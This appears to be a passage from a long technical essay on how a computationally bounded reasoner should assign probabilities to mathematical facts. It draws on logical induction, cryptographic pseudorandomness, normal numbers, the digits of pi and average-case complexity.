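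They leave open whether a predictor can pass the generalised test and also converge on every sentence, and whether its limits can be coherent as well. Limits are coherent if provable sentences get probability 1, disprovable ones get 0, and the probability of φ always equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". *Benford Test with Gaps* suggested that these aims might conflict, because every method it had for passing the test relied on stopping at the first unsettled sentence, which seemed to interfere with coherence.

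Two papers each make progress on one side of the problem. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) study algorithms that keep revising the probability of every sentence, and require more of them than coherence in the limit. For example, suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of triples of sentences, with exactly one provably true sentence in each. The probabilities given to the nth triple at stage n must then have a sum that approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by stage n. They construct an algorithm that meets their conditions and prove that its limits are coherent. But they see no reason why such an algorithm should give 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, and they could not yet reconcile their framework with the Benford test.

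Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study how to learn frequencies when the answers arrive later and later. They use an example with fair coins to show that total error is a poor way to compare forecasters. A forecaster must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and sees each result only after making all the predictions for that coin. The best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 or 1 per prediction. But each new coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average error falls to 0.1 or less and the gambler appears to be the better forecaster.

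The EvOp algorithm compares forecasters only on sequences of predictions in which each prediction was made after the result of the previous one was known, so a coin toss that determines several outcomes counts at most once. If some forecaster on EvOp's list makes the best possible predictions for a subsequence, EvOp's predictions converge to the same values, though the convergence may be extremely slow. The proof assumes that the outcomes are truly random. Extending it to mathematical facts would require a definition of randomness relative to polynomial-time forecasters, and the paper that introduced EvOp had no satisfactory one. EvOp's probabilities are also not expected to be coherent.

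### Learning pseudorandom frequencies

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* learns frequencies and converges to coherent probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues treat its probabilities on day n as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A trader is a polynomial-time program that outputs a trading strategy for each day, with trades that depend continuously on the prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay bounded.

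"Logical Induction" defines a sequence of decidable sentences as pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every system of weights that an efficient program can compute from the prices. Each weight must be between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. By the theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies, if a polynomial-time program can write out such a sequence, the price of its nth sentence on day n converges to p. If the price stayed well below p, a trader could keep buying shares that pay off with frequency p. The theorem applies to the original Benford sentences if they are pseudorandom in this sense with frequency log₁₀2.

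This definition is more lenient than that of an irreducible pattern because the frequencies must converge but can do so at any speed, whereas an irreducible pattern must keep within the bounds for coin tosses. It is stricter because the weights may depend on the predictor's own prices, while the selection rules for irreducible patterns are fixed programs with time limit T(N). Whether a sequence counts as pseudorandom can therefore depend on the predictor. A second version of the theorem also limits the total weight between each day n and a later day f(n). It covers sequences with growing blocks of identical truth values, like the repeated coins above, which are not irreducible patterns and in which the overall frequency of truth never converges.

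*Logical Induction* meets the convergence and coherence requirements in the two questions. The price of every sentence converges, the limits are coherent, and prices along the chain of double negations approach the same limit as the price of ψ. But the generalised Benford test covers every irreducible pattern that a program can recognise within T(N) steps, while the theorem covers only sequences that a program can write out in polynomial time. Computing the prices may also take longer than T(N), so an irreducible pattern could fail to be random relative to a rule that uses them. The theorem therefore doesn't settle either question in its original form.

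The theorem also leaves the shortage of examples unresolved, because it sets no limit on how long the price may take to come close to p. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

### Betting on a pseudorandom sequence

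*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a related theory that sets requirements for an agent's choices instead of its probabilities. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives it. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.

The agent must also consider a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a given time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward promised in these tests exceeds the total received by an amount that grows without limit.

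In one example, the agent chooses at each time t between a ticket that pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a sure payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 1/2 on average in the tests, so the estimate must eventually be at least that promise. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must earn the larger of 1/2 and x on average. It can do this only by taking the ticket when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

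By the same reasoning, an agent offered tickets that pay 1 if 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1 should learn to value them at about 0.301 if the digits are unpredictable. But in this theory, the agent receives its reward after each choice, so someone would have to find the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 to settle the third bet before the agent could make the fourth.

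## Pseudorandomness as probability for a limited observer

The sentences in an irreducible pattern have fixed truth values, but they look like coin tosses to anyone without enough time to work them out. Cryptographers have had an exact theory of this apparent randomness since the early 1980s. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, introduces it with a coin that Alice tosses and Bob has to call. If Bob calls before the toss, he is right half the time. He does no better if he calls while the coin is in the air, even though its motion already determines the result. Instruments that record the motion exactly do not help him unless he can process the readings before the coin lands. With a fast enough computer, he might do much better.

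### Distributions that no efficient test separates

For each size n, let Xₙ and Yₙ be random strings of bits whose length is polynomial in n. A test D is a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly with coin tosses of its own, that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]|

The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every such test has a negligible advantage. D reads a single sample, but if efficient programs can generate both distributions, its advantage remains negligible even with a polynomial number of samples.

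A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that stretches a seed of k bits into a longer string. If the seed is uniformly random, the output must be computationally indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. The two distributions can still differ greatly. A generator that doubles the length of its seed can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2²ᵏ possible strings, which for k = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. A test that tried every seed would recognise the outputs almost perfectly, but it would need about 2ᵏ steps.

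Goldreich warns that many generators in everyday use have only passed a list of statistical tests and may fail another. A generator that meets the definition can replace the coin tosses in any efficient algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with the generator's bits than with real coin tosses, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the definition rules out.

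### One-way functions and hard-core bits

A function f is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it but no such algorithm can invert it on typical inputs. More precisely, for a uniformly random x of n bits, every polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(x).

Squaring modulo a product N of two large primes is a candidate. A small example of N is the licence plate number 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099. The square of 5,000 is 25,000,000, which leaves remainder 2,155,513 when divided by N. Reversing this step is harder, because the remainder has four square roots modulo N: 5,000, 623,178, 6,991,651 and 7,609,829.

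Finding these roots is as hard as factoring N. The difference between the first two is 618,178 = 22 × 28,099, and Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the factor it shares with N. Anyone with a fast method for finding square roots modulo N could therefore square a random number and compute a root of the result. With probability 1/2, this root would be neither the original number nor its negative, and its difference from the original number would yield a factor of N. So squaring is one-way if factoring such products is hard on average.

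A one-way function can reveal much of its input. For example, if f is one-way, so is the function that maps (x, r) to (f(x), r), although it reveals half of its input. A hard-core predicate of f is a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but hard to guess from f(x), meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) can guess it with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

The primes 271 and 28,099 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. When N is the product of two such primes, exactly one of the four square roots of a typical square modulo N is itself a square, and whether this root is odd or even is a hard-core bit if factoring is hard. Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub built a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo N. With N = 271 × 28,099 = 7,614,829 and a starting value of 4,000,000, the next values are 3,053,873, 319,643, 3,486,756, 4,548,757 and 1,745,182.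 Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, these six numbers give the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. This N is far too small to be secure, but when N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the bits from coin tosses.

Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a hard-core bit that works for any one-way function f. They attach a random string r to the input x and reveal r along with f(x). The hard-core bit is the sum, modulo 2, of the digits of x at the positions where r has a 1. For example, if x is 10110 and r is 01101, the second, third and fifth digits of x are added. These are 0, 1 and 0, so the bit is 1.

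Suppose an algorithm always guessed this bit correctly. Flipping one digit of r changes the bit exactly when x has a 1 in that position, so n + 1 guesses would reveal all of x. The same idea, with majority votes, works for an algorithm that is wrong on 10% of all r. It fails for one that is right on only 55% of all r, because each digit of x depends on two guesses, and at least one of them may be wrong more than half the time.

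Goldreich and Levin handle this case by building a list of candidates for x digit by digit and discarding beginnings that fit the guesses badly. The list stays short because the bits for different candidates are uncorrelated as r varies. The squares of the candidates' correlations with the guesses therefore add up to at most 1. Guesses that are right 55% of the time have a correlation of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 with the true bits, so at most 100 candidates can fit them that well. Applying f to each candidate shows which one is correct.

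### Turning a test into a predictor

A generator's output is next-bit unpredictable if no polynomial-time algorithm that sees the first i bits can guess the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2. Yao (1982) showed that this apparently weaker property is equivalent to passing every efficient test.

One direction is easy to prove. If an algorithm can predict the next bit, a test can run it on the beginning of a string and check whether the prediction is right. The prediction would be right only half the time if the string came from coin tosses.

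The other direction uses a hybrid argument. Suppose that a test D outputs 1 with probability 0.60 on a generator's four-bit strings and 0.50 on random ones. The proof uses mixed strings that begin with bits from the generator and end with coin tosses. Each row of the table has one more generator bit than the row above it.

| Generator bits at the start | Probability that D outputs 1 | Success in predicting the last of these bits |
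|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

To predict bit i + 1 from the first i bits, the predictor picks a value c at random for it, fills the rest of the string with coin tosses and runs D. If D outputs 1, the predictor answers c; otherwise it answers the opposite. Let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 when the first i bits come from the generator. Let a be that probability when c is the true bit, and b when it is not. Then a = pᵢ₊₁, while pᵢ = (a + b)/2, because a random bit is the true one half the time. The predictor is right with probability

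a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)

The third column follows from this formula. The gains at the four positions add up to the test's advantage of 0.10, so a predictor that chooses its position at random is right with probability 0.525. In general, a test with advantage ε over n bits gives a predictor with advantage ε/n. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the predictor is right 50.01% of the time, which would take tens of millions of guesses to notice. This is still a success under the theory's definition, because n is polynomial in k and a non-negligible advantage divided by a polynomial is still non-negligible.

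### From encryption to one-way functions

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced computational indistinguishability in 1982 to define secure encryption. That year, Manuel Blum and Micali built a generator whose next bit is unpredictable if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Yao gave the general definition of indistinguishability as part of a theory of the information that a feasible computation can extract.

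He also showed how to turn any one-way permutation (a one-way function that rearranges the strings of each length) into one with a hard-core bit. His construction cuts the input into k³ pieces of k bits and applies the original function to each. Goldreich and Levin objected that the pieces are too small for inputs of practical size. A million-bit input has pieces of about 32 bits, and a computer can invert the function on each by trying all four billion possibilities.

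Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby then removed the requirement that the function be a permutation, proving that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. They announced the result at conferences in 1989 and 1990 and published the full proof in 1999.

The proof that a pseudorandom generator gives a one-way function is short. Given a generator G that doubles the length of its seed, let f(x, y) = G(x), ignoring y. An algorithm that could invert f would find a seed for most of the generator's outputs. It would almost never find one for a random string, since almost no strings are outputs, so it could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. The converse is much harder to prove. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the pseudorandomness of every generator of this kind depends on a conjecture. A proof would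 also show that P is not equal to NP.

### What a probability of 1/2 depends on

If f is one-to-one, f(x) determines the hard-core bit b(x), but no efficient method of guessing b(x) from f(x) does noticeably better than a coin toss. It is therefore natural to say that the bit has probability 1/2 for an observer who knows f(x) but is limited to efficient methods. Kosoy and Appel use such bits as a simple example in which the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator.

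The statement depends on x being random. For a single known x, either the program that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is right. Likewise, no single string of bits passes every test, because one test compares its input with that string. The definition only excludes programs that do well on average over all seeds, so the probability of 1/2 describes the procedure for drawing questions, not any one answer.

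It also depends on how much time and advice the observers have. An observer with time to try all seeds can work out the bit. If tests have no advice, a generator's bits might make a randomised algorithm fail on certain inputs, as long as no efficient program can find those inputs. Goldreich shows that when tests have polynomial advice, an algorithm for a yes-or-no question can fail this way on only finitely many inputs, since the advice could otherwise supply the bad ones.

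Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single strings. Under it, a string is random if no much shorter program prints it, however long the program takes. A long pseudorandom output is therefore not random, because a short program can contain G and the seed. The first digits of 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on are not random either, because a short program can print them all. The cryptographic definition does not apply to the Benford sentences, because their sequence has no seed.

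### Single infinite sequences

No program can store an infinite sequence, so a fixed sequence can pass every test in a suitable class. Per Martin-Löf defined randomness this way in 1966, using computable tests with no time limit. No program can print a sequence that is random in his sense. In 1986, Ker-I Ko studied versions in which the tests must run in polynomial time.

Jack Lutz's theory of resource-bounded measure uses gamblers instead. A gambler bets on each bit of a sequence after seeing all the earlier ones. Let d(w) be the gambler's capital after the bits w. For a coin with probability p of landing 1, the bets are fair if

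d(w) = (1 − p)·d(w0) + p·d(w1)

A martingale is a nonnegative function d that satisfies this equation. It succeeds on a sequence if the capital is unbounded as the bets continue. A sequence looks random to polynomial-time observers if no martingale computable in time polynomial in the length of w succeeds on it.

For example, suppose that 60% of the bits in a sequence are 1s and a gambler bets at the odds for a fair coin. If she always stakes a fifth of her capital on 1, each 1 multiplies it by 1.2 and each 0 by 0.8. After a thousand bits, she has turned one dollar into more than 500 million. Tosses of a fair coin would leave her with one dollar on average.

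In ordinary probability theory, any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses has probability 0. Lutz counts a set of sequences as having measure 0 only if one efficient martingale, or betting strategy, succeeds on all of them. So if no efficient martingale succeeds on a sequence, the set containing only that sequence does not have measure 0 in his sense.

A program can print some of these sequences, unlike Martin-Löf's random sequences, though it needs more than polynomial time. In outline, the program simulates the polynomial-time gamblers together, giving the first a starting capital of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Because the bets are fair, at least one choice of the next bit does not increase their total capital. The program always prints such a bit, so the total never exceeds 1 and no gambler's capital grows without limit. This works for any computable p, including log₁₀2, so a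 sequence fixed by a rule can look to every polynomial-time gambler like tosses of a coin with bias of about 0.301.

The time limit here is polynomial in the number of bits already seen. The gambler is given every earlier result without having to compute it, whereas the selection rules for irreducible patterns are not given earlier results. Kosoy and Appel regard Lutz's theory as closely related to their own idea of probability for a polynomial-time observer, but leave a formal comparison to future work.

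### Entropy for a limited observer

The Shannon entropy of a random string X measures its unpredictability in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/Pr[X = x]), so n tosses of a fair coin have entropy n. The output of a generator that doubles a k-bit seed has entropy at most k, since the seed is its only source of randomness, but to an efficient observer it looks as if it had entropy 2k. Håstad and his co-authors say that a distribution has pseudoentropy at least m if it is computationally indistinguishable from one with entropy at least m.

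Vadhan (2019), in *Computational Entropy*, explains the construction of pseudorandom generators through the gap between real entropy and apparent entropy, or pseudoentropy. Every one-way function produces some gap, and repetition and hashing turn it into pseudorandom bits. For example, if f is a permutation of n-bit strings with a hard-core bit b, the pair (f(x), b(x)) has entropy n but pseudoentropy of about n + 1.

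A gap of one bit is hard to use directly, because entropy is an average and individual samples can be much more or less predictable. Taking t independent copies helps, because the gap grows in proportion to t, while the deviation from the average grows roughly as n√t for n-bit samples. With a million copies of 100-bit samples, the gap is a million bits and the deviation is about 100,000 bits, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Hashing can then extract an output that looks uniformly random and is longer than the seed.

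The original construction for general one-way functions was complicated and inefficient. According to Goldreich, with a k-bit seed it is only guaranteed to be as secure as the one-way function is on inputs of about k^(1/8) bits. For a million-bit seed, that is fewer than six bits. Vadhan describes later constructions that use more refined notions of entropy and are much simpler and more efficient.

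Finzi and colleagues also ask how much of the information in data a bounded observer can learn as structure. They consider programs P that can generate n-bit strings and compute the probability of each one within T(n) steps. For a random string X, they choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to X and E denotes the average over X. For the best program, they call the first term the epiplexity of X and the second its time-bounded entropy. The second term is a proper score, like the Brier score. The first rules out memorising a large table unless the better predictions repay its length.

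Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator's output is similar on both measures for polynomial-time observers. If no test has an advantage above ε(k), an n-bit output has time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε(k) and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε(k). If a generator stretches 1,000 bits to a million, its output has Shannon entropy of at most 1,000 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million when ε(k) is small enough.

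Finzi and colleagues' results on structure are weaker. If one-way functions exist that resist algorithms with polynomial advice, some distributions have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. The proof does not construct such a distribution, and they concede that logarithmic growth is very modest. They want to use epiplexity to choose training data for machine learning. Searching all programs is infeasible, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks.

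As with the hard-core bit, the seed must be random for the output to have a million bits of time-bounded entropy. If the output is one fixed string, a program can contain the generator and the seed and assign that string probability 1. This program is about 1,000 bits long, plus a constant, so the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy total at most that. An efficient observer has no known way to find the seed from the string, but the definition requires only that the program exist.

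## Digits of pi and normal numbers

The digits of π are another fixed sequence with no seed, yet most people would assign probability 1/10 to a remote digit being 7. Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, asked whether the standard theory could allow for the effort of thinking when someone has to bet on such a digit, or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking replied that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general.

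In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues say they would distrust the methods of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 9. They think a good reasoner should learn to assign probability 1/10 to a distant digit being a 7, provided no efficient method of guessing the digits exists. That condition doesn't follow from how often 7 occurs, because a tenth of the digits could be 7s even if a quick calculation showed exactly where they were.

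### Normal numbers

A number is normal in base 10 if every block of k digits occurs in its decimal expansion with a limiting frequency of 10⁻ᵏ. For example, a tenth of a normal number's digits are 7s, and a hundredth of its pairs of adjacent digits are 77. In base b, the frequency must be b⁻ᵏ. Equal frequencies of single digits are not enough. In the repeating decimal 0.01234567890123456789…, each digit has frequency 1/10, but the pair 01 also has frequency 1/10 instead of 1/100, and 00 never occurs.

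Émile Borel introduced normal numbers in 1909 and proved that almost all real numbers are normal in every base. The digits of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 behave like rolls of a fair ten-sided die, so by the law of large numbers, any given block has the right frequency with probability 1. There are only countably many blocks and bases, so with probability 1 every block has the right frequency in every base. The proof does not produce an example of a normal number.

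Johann Lambert proved in 1761 that π is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating cycle. The digits of an irrational number can still all be 0s and 1s. As of August 2026, Razeto and Rossi knew of no proof that π is normal (*Can π generate itself?*, 2026). Mathematicians could not even show that 7 occurs infinitely often among its digits.

A more recent claim concerns how closely fractions can approximate π. The irrationality exponent of a number is, roughly speaking, the largest μ for which infinitely many fractions p/q come within 1/q^μ of it. Almost all real numbers have exponent 2. Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, reports that the AI company OpenAI has published a proof that π does too. The proof is one of a batch of several hundred preprints. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote on 10 October that OpenAI had already withdrawn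 three proofs from the batch and that 14 others had needed repairs.

Even if the proof is correct, it falls far short of showing that π is normal. A run of m zeros after the nth digit puts π within 10^−(n+m) of a fraction with denominator 10ⁿ. If π has exponent 2, such a run cannot be much longer than n when n is large. The best earlier bound on the exponent, about 7.1, allowed runs of about 6n. But a normal number cannot have infinitely many runs even n/100 long, because each one would disturb the frequency of 0. The number 0.1101000100000001…, with 1s in places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has exponent 2 but is not normal, because almost all its digits are 0.

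### Counting the digits

The digits of π computed so far look normal. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted every block of one, two and three digits in the first 22,459,157,718,361 decimal digits, and did the same for 18.7 trillion digits in base 16. If the decimal digits were random, each one's frequency would typically differ from 1/10 by about 0.00000006. None of the 5,478 blocks in the two bases had a frequency more than four standard deviations from the expected value, and random digits would produce about 0.35 such outliers on average.

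In November 2025, the technology publication StorageReview computed a record 314 trillion digits of pi. Razeto and Rossi split the digits into blocks of seven and counted how often each of the ten million possible blocks occurred in each of the 628 files of digits. Each block was expected to occur about 7,100 times per file, and the counts differed from this by about as much as chance would produce.

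They also used pairs of blocks as the coordinates of 22.4 trillion points in a square. If the points are evenly spread, π/4 of them should fall inside a quarter circle. The fraction they found gives an estimate of 3.14159313 for π, about 1.4 standard errors from the true value.

Such counts cannot prove normality, since a number can begin with any finite string of digits and continue with only zeros. They also cover only short blocks. There are 10¹⁵ blocks of 15 digits, more than three times the number of digits computed, so most of them do not appear in those digits.

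### Finding a digit without the earlier ones

Until 1995, mathematicians widely believed that finding the nth digit of π took about as much work as finding all the digits before it. Simon Plouffe then discovered a formula that he published with David Bailey and Peter Borwein:

π = Σ 16⁻ⁱ · [4/(8i + 1) − 2/(8i + 4) − 1/(8i + 5) − 1/(8i + 6)], summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

In base 16, multiplying by 16ⁿ moves the point n places to the right. Digit n + 1 of π after the point is therefore the first digit of the fractional part of 16ⁿπ. To find it, one can discard the whole-number part of each term separately, which keeps the numbers small.

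For n = 1,000, the first fraction for i = 3 is 4 × 16⁹⁹⁷/25. The power has 1,201 digits, but only its remainder on division by 25 affects the fractional part. The remainders of the powers of 16 repeat in the cycle 16, 6, 21, 11, 1, so 16⁹⁹⁷ leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying by 4 gives 24, so the fractional part is 24/25, or 0.96. For larger denominators, repeated squaring finds the remainder in about log n multiplications. The terms beyond i = n shrink so fast that a few usually suffice.

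The method needs little memory, and the number of steps grows slightly faster than n. It works in base 16, and therefore in base 2, but nobody knows a similar formula for base 10. Record-setters use such formulas to check their results. Yee and Kondo report in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* that their main computation took 94 days and the check took 46 hours.

In 2001, Bailey and Richard Crandall proposed a hypothesis that would turn the formula into a proof of normality in base 16. Putting the four fractions over a common denominator gives

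r(i) = (120i² + 151i + 47) / (512i⁴ + 1024i³ + 712i² + 194i + 15)

The sequence starts with the fractional part of r(0). Each later value comes from multiplying the previous one by 16, adding the next r(i) and keeping only the fractional part. The first four values are 0.1333, 0.2628, 0.2464 and 0.9627. Multiplying each by 16 and dropping the fraction gives 2, 4, 3 and 15, which are the first four base-16 digits of π after the point. The values get ever closer to the fractional parts of π, 16π, 16²π and so on.

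The Bailey–Crandall hypothesis applies to every process of this kind in which r is a ratio of two polynomials with integer coefficients, where the denominator has the higher degree and is never zero at a positive integer. It states that the values either spread evenly between 0 and 1 or approach a finite set of points. Bailey and Crandall proved that the second case occurs only for rational numbers. Since π is irrational, the hypothesis implies that its values spread evenly, which is equivalent to π being normal in base 16. This would not settle how often 7 appears in the decimal digits of π, because a number can be normal in base 16 but not in base 10.

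### The same digit as an easy and a hard question

Whether the nth digit of pi is easy to compute depends on whether running time is measured against n or against the number of digits in n. The fastest methods compute the first n decimal digits in only slightly more than n steps, so a predictor with time polynomial in n can compute the answer. But if n has k digits, it is about 10ᵏ, and the known methods take a number of steps exponential in k. The record computation, at a 15-digit index, took more than three months. The same machine would need over two billion years to reach an index ten billion times larger, which has only 25 digits.

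The traders in *Logical Induction* have time polynomial in n, so they can compute the nth digit of pi on day n. If the price on day n concerns that digit, it must approach the correct value of 0 or 1, and the condition in the paper's example fails. A market that prices the 2ⁿth digit on day n is a better example. Oesterheld and colleagues' tickets likewise pay the 2ᵗth binary digit at time t.

The generalised Benford test can also require a predictor to predict the actual digits of pi. If the list of sentences runs from short to long, the claim that the nth digit is a 7 comes after roughly n/10 similar claims with shorter indices, so its position N is at least about n/10. With T(N) = N², a program has time to compute the digit and recognise the true claims, so a predictor that passes the test must give them probabilities approaching 1, as it must for the last digit of 3↑ⁿ3.

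### A normal number with predictable digits

In 1933, David Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112…, which consists of the whole numbers written in order, is normal in base 10. Its digits are nevertheless easy to find. To find the millionth, first count the places that the shorter numbers fill:

9 + 180 + 2,700 + 36,000 + 450,000 = 488,889

The numbers from 1 to 99,999, written in order, fill the first 488,889 places. The remaining 511,111 places hold the 85,185 six-digit numbers from 100000 to 185184 and one further digit. The millionth digit is therefore the first digit of 185185, which is 1.

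The same calculation takes time polynomial in k for an index with k digits. Always assigning probability 1/10 to "this digit is a 7" is well calibrated in the long run, and its Brier score approaches 0.09, but the calculation scores 0. Normality alone therefore does not make 1/10 the best efficient prediction.

Champernowne's number also fails the kind of test that π passes. Whole numbers never begin with 0, so only 38,889 of its first 488,889 digits are 0s, about 48 standard deviations too few. The proportion of 0s reaches one tenth only in the limit. Adrian Belshaw and Peter Borwein's *strong normality* excludes such numbers by requiring digit counts to deviate from their expected values by as much as the law of the iterated logarithm gives for random digits, but some computable numbers also meet this requirement.

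### Gamblers with a fixed memory

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm showed in 1972 that a sequence of digits is normal exactly when no gambler with a fixed, finite number of internal states can grow her capital without limit by betting on each digit at fair odds. The gambler predicts each digit by dividing her capital among the ten possibilities according to her current state, and the digit that appears determines her next state.

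If a sequence is not normal, some gambler can exploit a block that appears with the wrong frequency. Suppose that a tenth of the digits are 1s, but 12% of the digits that follow a 1 are 7s. A gambler with two states can remember whether the last digit was a 1. Whenever it was, she stakes 1/45 of her capital on 7. A win multiplies her capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 44/45. After 10,000 bets, with 1,200 wins, her capital has grown by a factor of more than a billion.

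In a normal sequence, whatever state a gambler keeps returning to, each digit follows it a tenth of the time. If she puts a share q(d) of her capital on the digit d, the average logarithm of her growth factor in that state is

(1/10) · Σ log(10·q(d)), summed over the ten digits

This is zero when every share is 1/10 and negative otherwise, so uneven bets lose money in the long run. If the number is normal, 1/10 is therefore the best answer for a predictor that reads the digits in order with a fixed memory.

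A gambler needs memory that grows with log n to keep track of her place in Champernowne's number, and she can then win every bet. Chee Yap proved in 2010 that memory proportional to log n is also enough to compute the nth binary digit of π, and the same holds for decimal digits. So even if π is normal, a gambler with this much memory can win every bet on its digits.

The table places these gamblers on a wider scale. The sequences in the third row are like those in Lutz's theory, but use ten digits instead of two. A gambler wins if her capital grows without limit. The variable n is the number of digits she has seen.

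| Sequence | Fixed number of states | Time polynomial in n | Any computable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champernowne's number | No gambler wins | Some gambler wins | Some gambler wins |
| π | No gambler wins if π is normal | Some gambler wins | Some gambler wins |
| Computable sequence built to defeat polynomial-time gamblers | No gambler wins | No gambler wins | Some gambler wins |
| Rolls of a fair ten-sided die (with probability 1) | No gambler wins | No gambler wins | No gambler wins |

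### When 1/10 is the best efficient prediction

None of these gamblers faces Savage's problem, because each has at least n turns before she reaches the nth digit. His bettor receives only the index. To put her problem precisely, draw n uniformly from the numbers with k digits, and let d(n) be the nth decimal digit of π. Let S be any program that reads n, may toss coins and accepts or rejects within a time polynomial in k. For 1/10 to be the best efficient prediction that d(n) is a 7, up to a negligible difference in Brier score, the quantity

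|Pr[S accepts n and d(n) = 7] − Pr[S accepts n]/10|

must be negligible in k for every S.

Suppose S accepted a tenth of the indices and 12% of the digits there were 7s. The quantity would be 0.002, and a predictor could lower its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.02² = 0.00004 by answering 0.12 at those indices. Conversely, if some predictor beats the constant answer by a non-negligible amount, then a program that accepts each n with the probability the predictor gives violates the condition, unless the program that accepts every n already does.

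Neither this condition nor normality implies the other. Champernowne's number is normal but does not satisfy the condition. If π satisfies the condition, so does the number 0.1144115599…, in which each decimal digit of π appears twice in a row, because finding one of its digits means finding a digit of π at about half the index. But this number is not normal, because at least half of its pairs of neighbouring digits consist of two equal digits.

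Advice cannot simply supply the answers, because the index is random and advice of polynomial length can list only a negligible share of the 9 × 10ᵏ⁻¹ digits that could be asked about.

Digit counts test the condition only for a few simple programs S, such as one that accepts every index. The main reason to believe it for all efficient programs is that nobody has found a fast method, and the 1995 discovery shows that a shortcut can go undiscovered for a long time. A proof would also have to establish that some problems solvable with polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time, which is a famous open problem. By Yap's theorem, memory polynomial in k is enough to find the digit, so if all such problems were solvable in polynomial time, an efficient predictor could find every digit with certainty.

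## Average-case complexity and distributional problems

A distributional problem pairs a yes-or-no question about strings with a probability distribution Dₙ over the strings of each size n. For example, the string could encode a random index, and the question could be whether the digit of π at that index is a 7. Average-case complexity theory studies how well efficient algorithms can answer such questions when the strings are drawn from Dₙ.

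Most of complexity theory judges an algorithm by its worst input. The field's central open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once, is in NP because the route itself is the certificate. The problem is also NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

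If P is not equal to NP, every polynomial-time algorithm gives the wrong answer for infinitely many networks, but those networks may be very unusual. If a coin toss decides whether a line joins each pair of points, known algorithms solve the problem in expected linear time, as Hirahara (2021) notes in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*. A bounded predictor that faces only these random networks can answer 0 or 1 and almost always be right.

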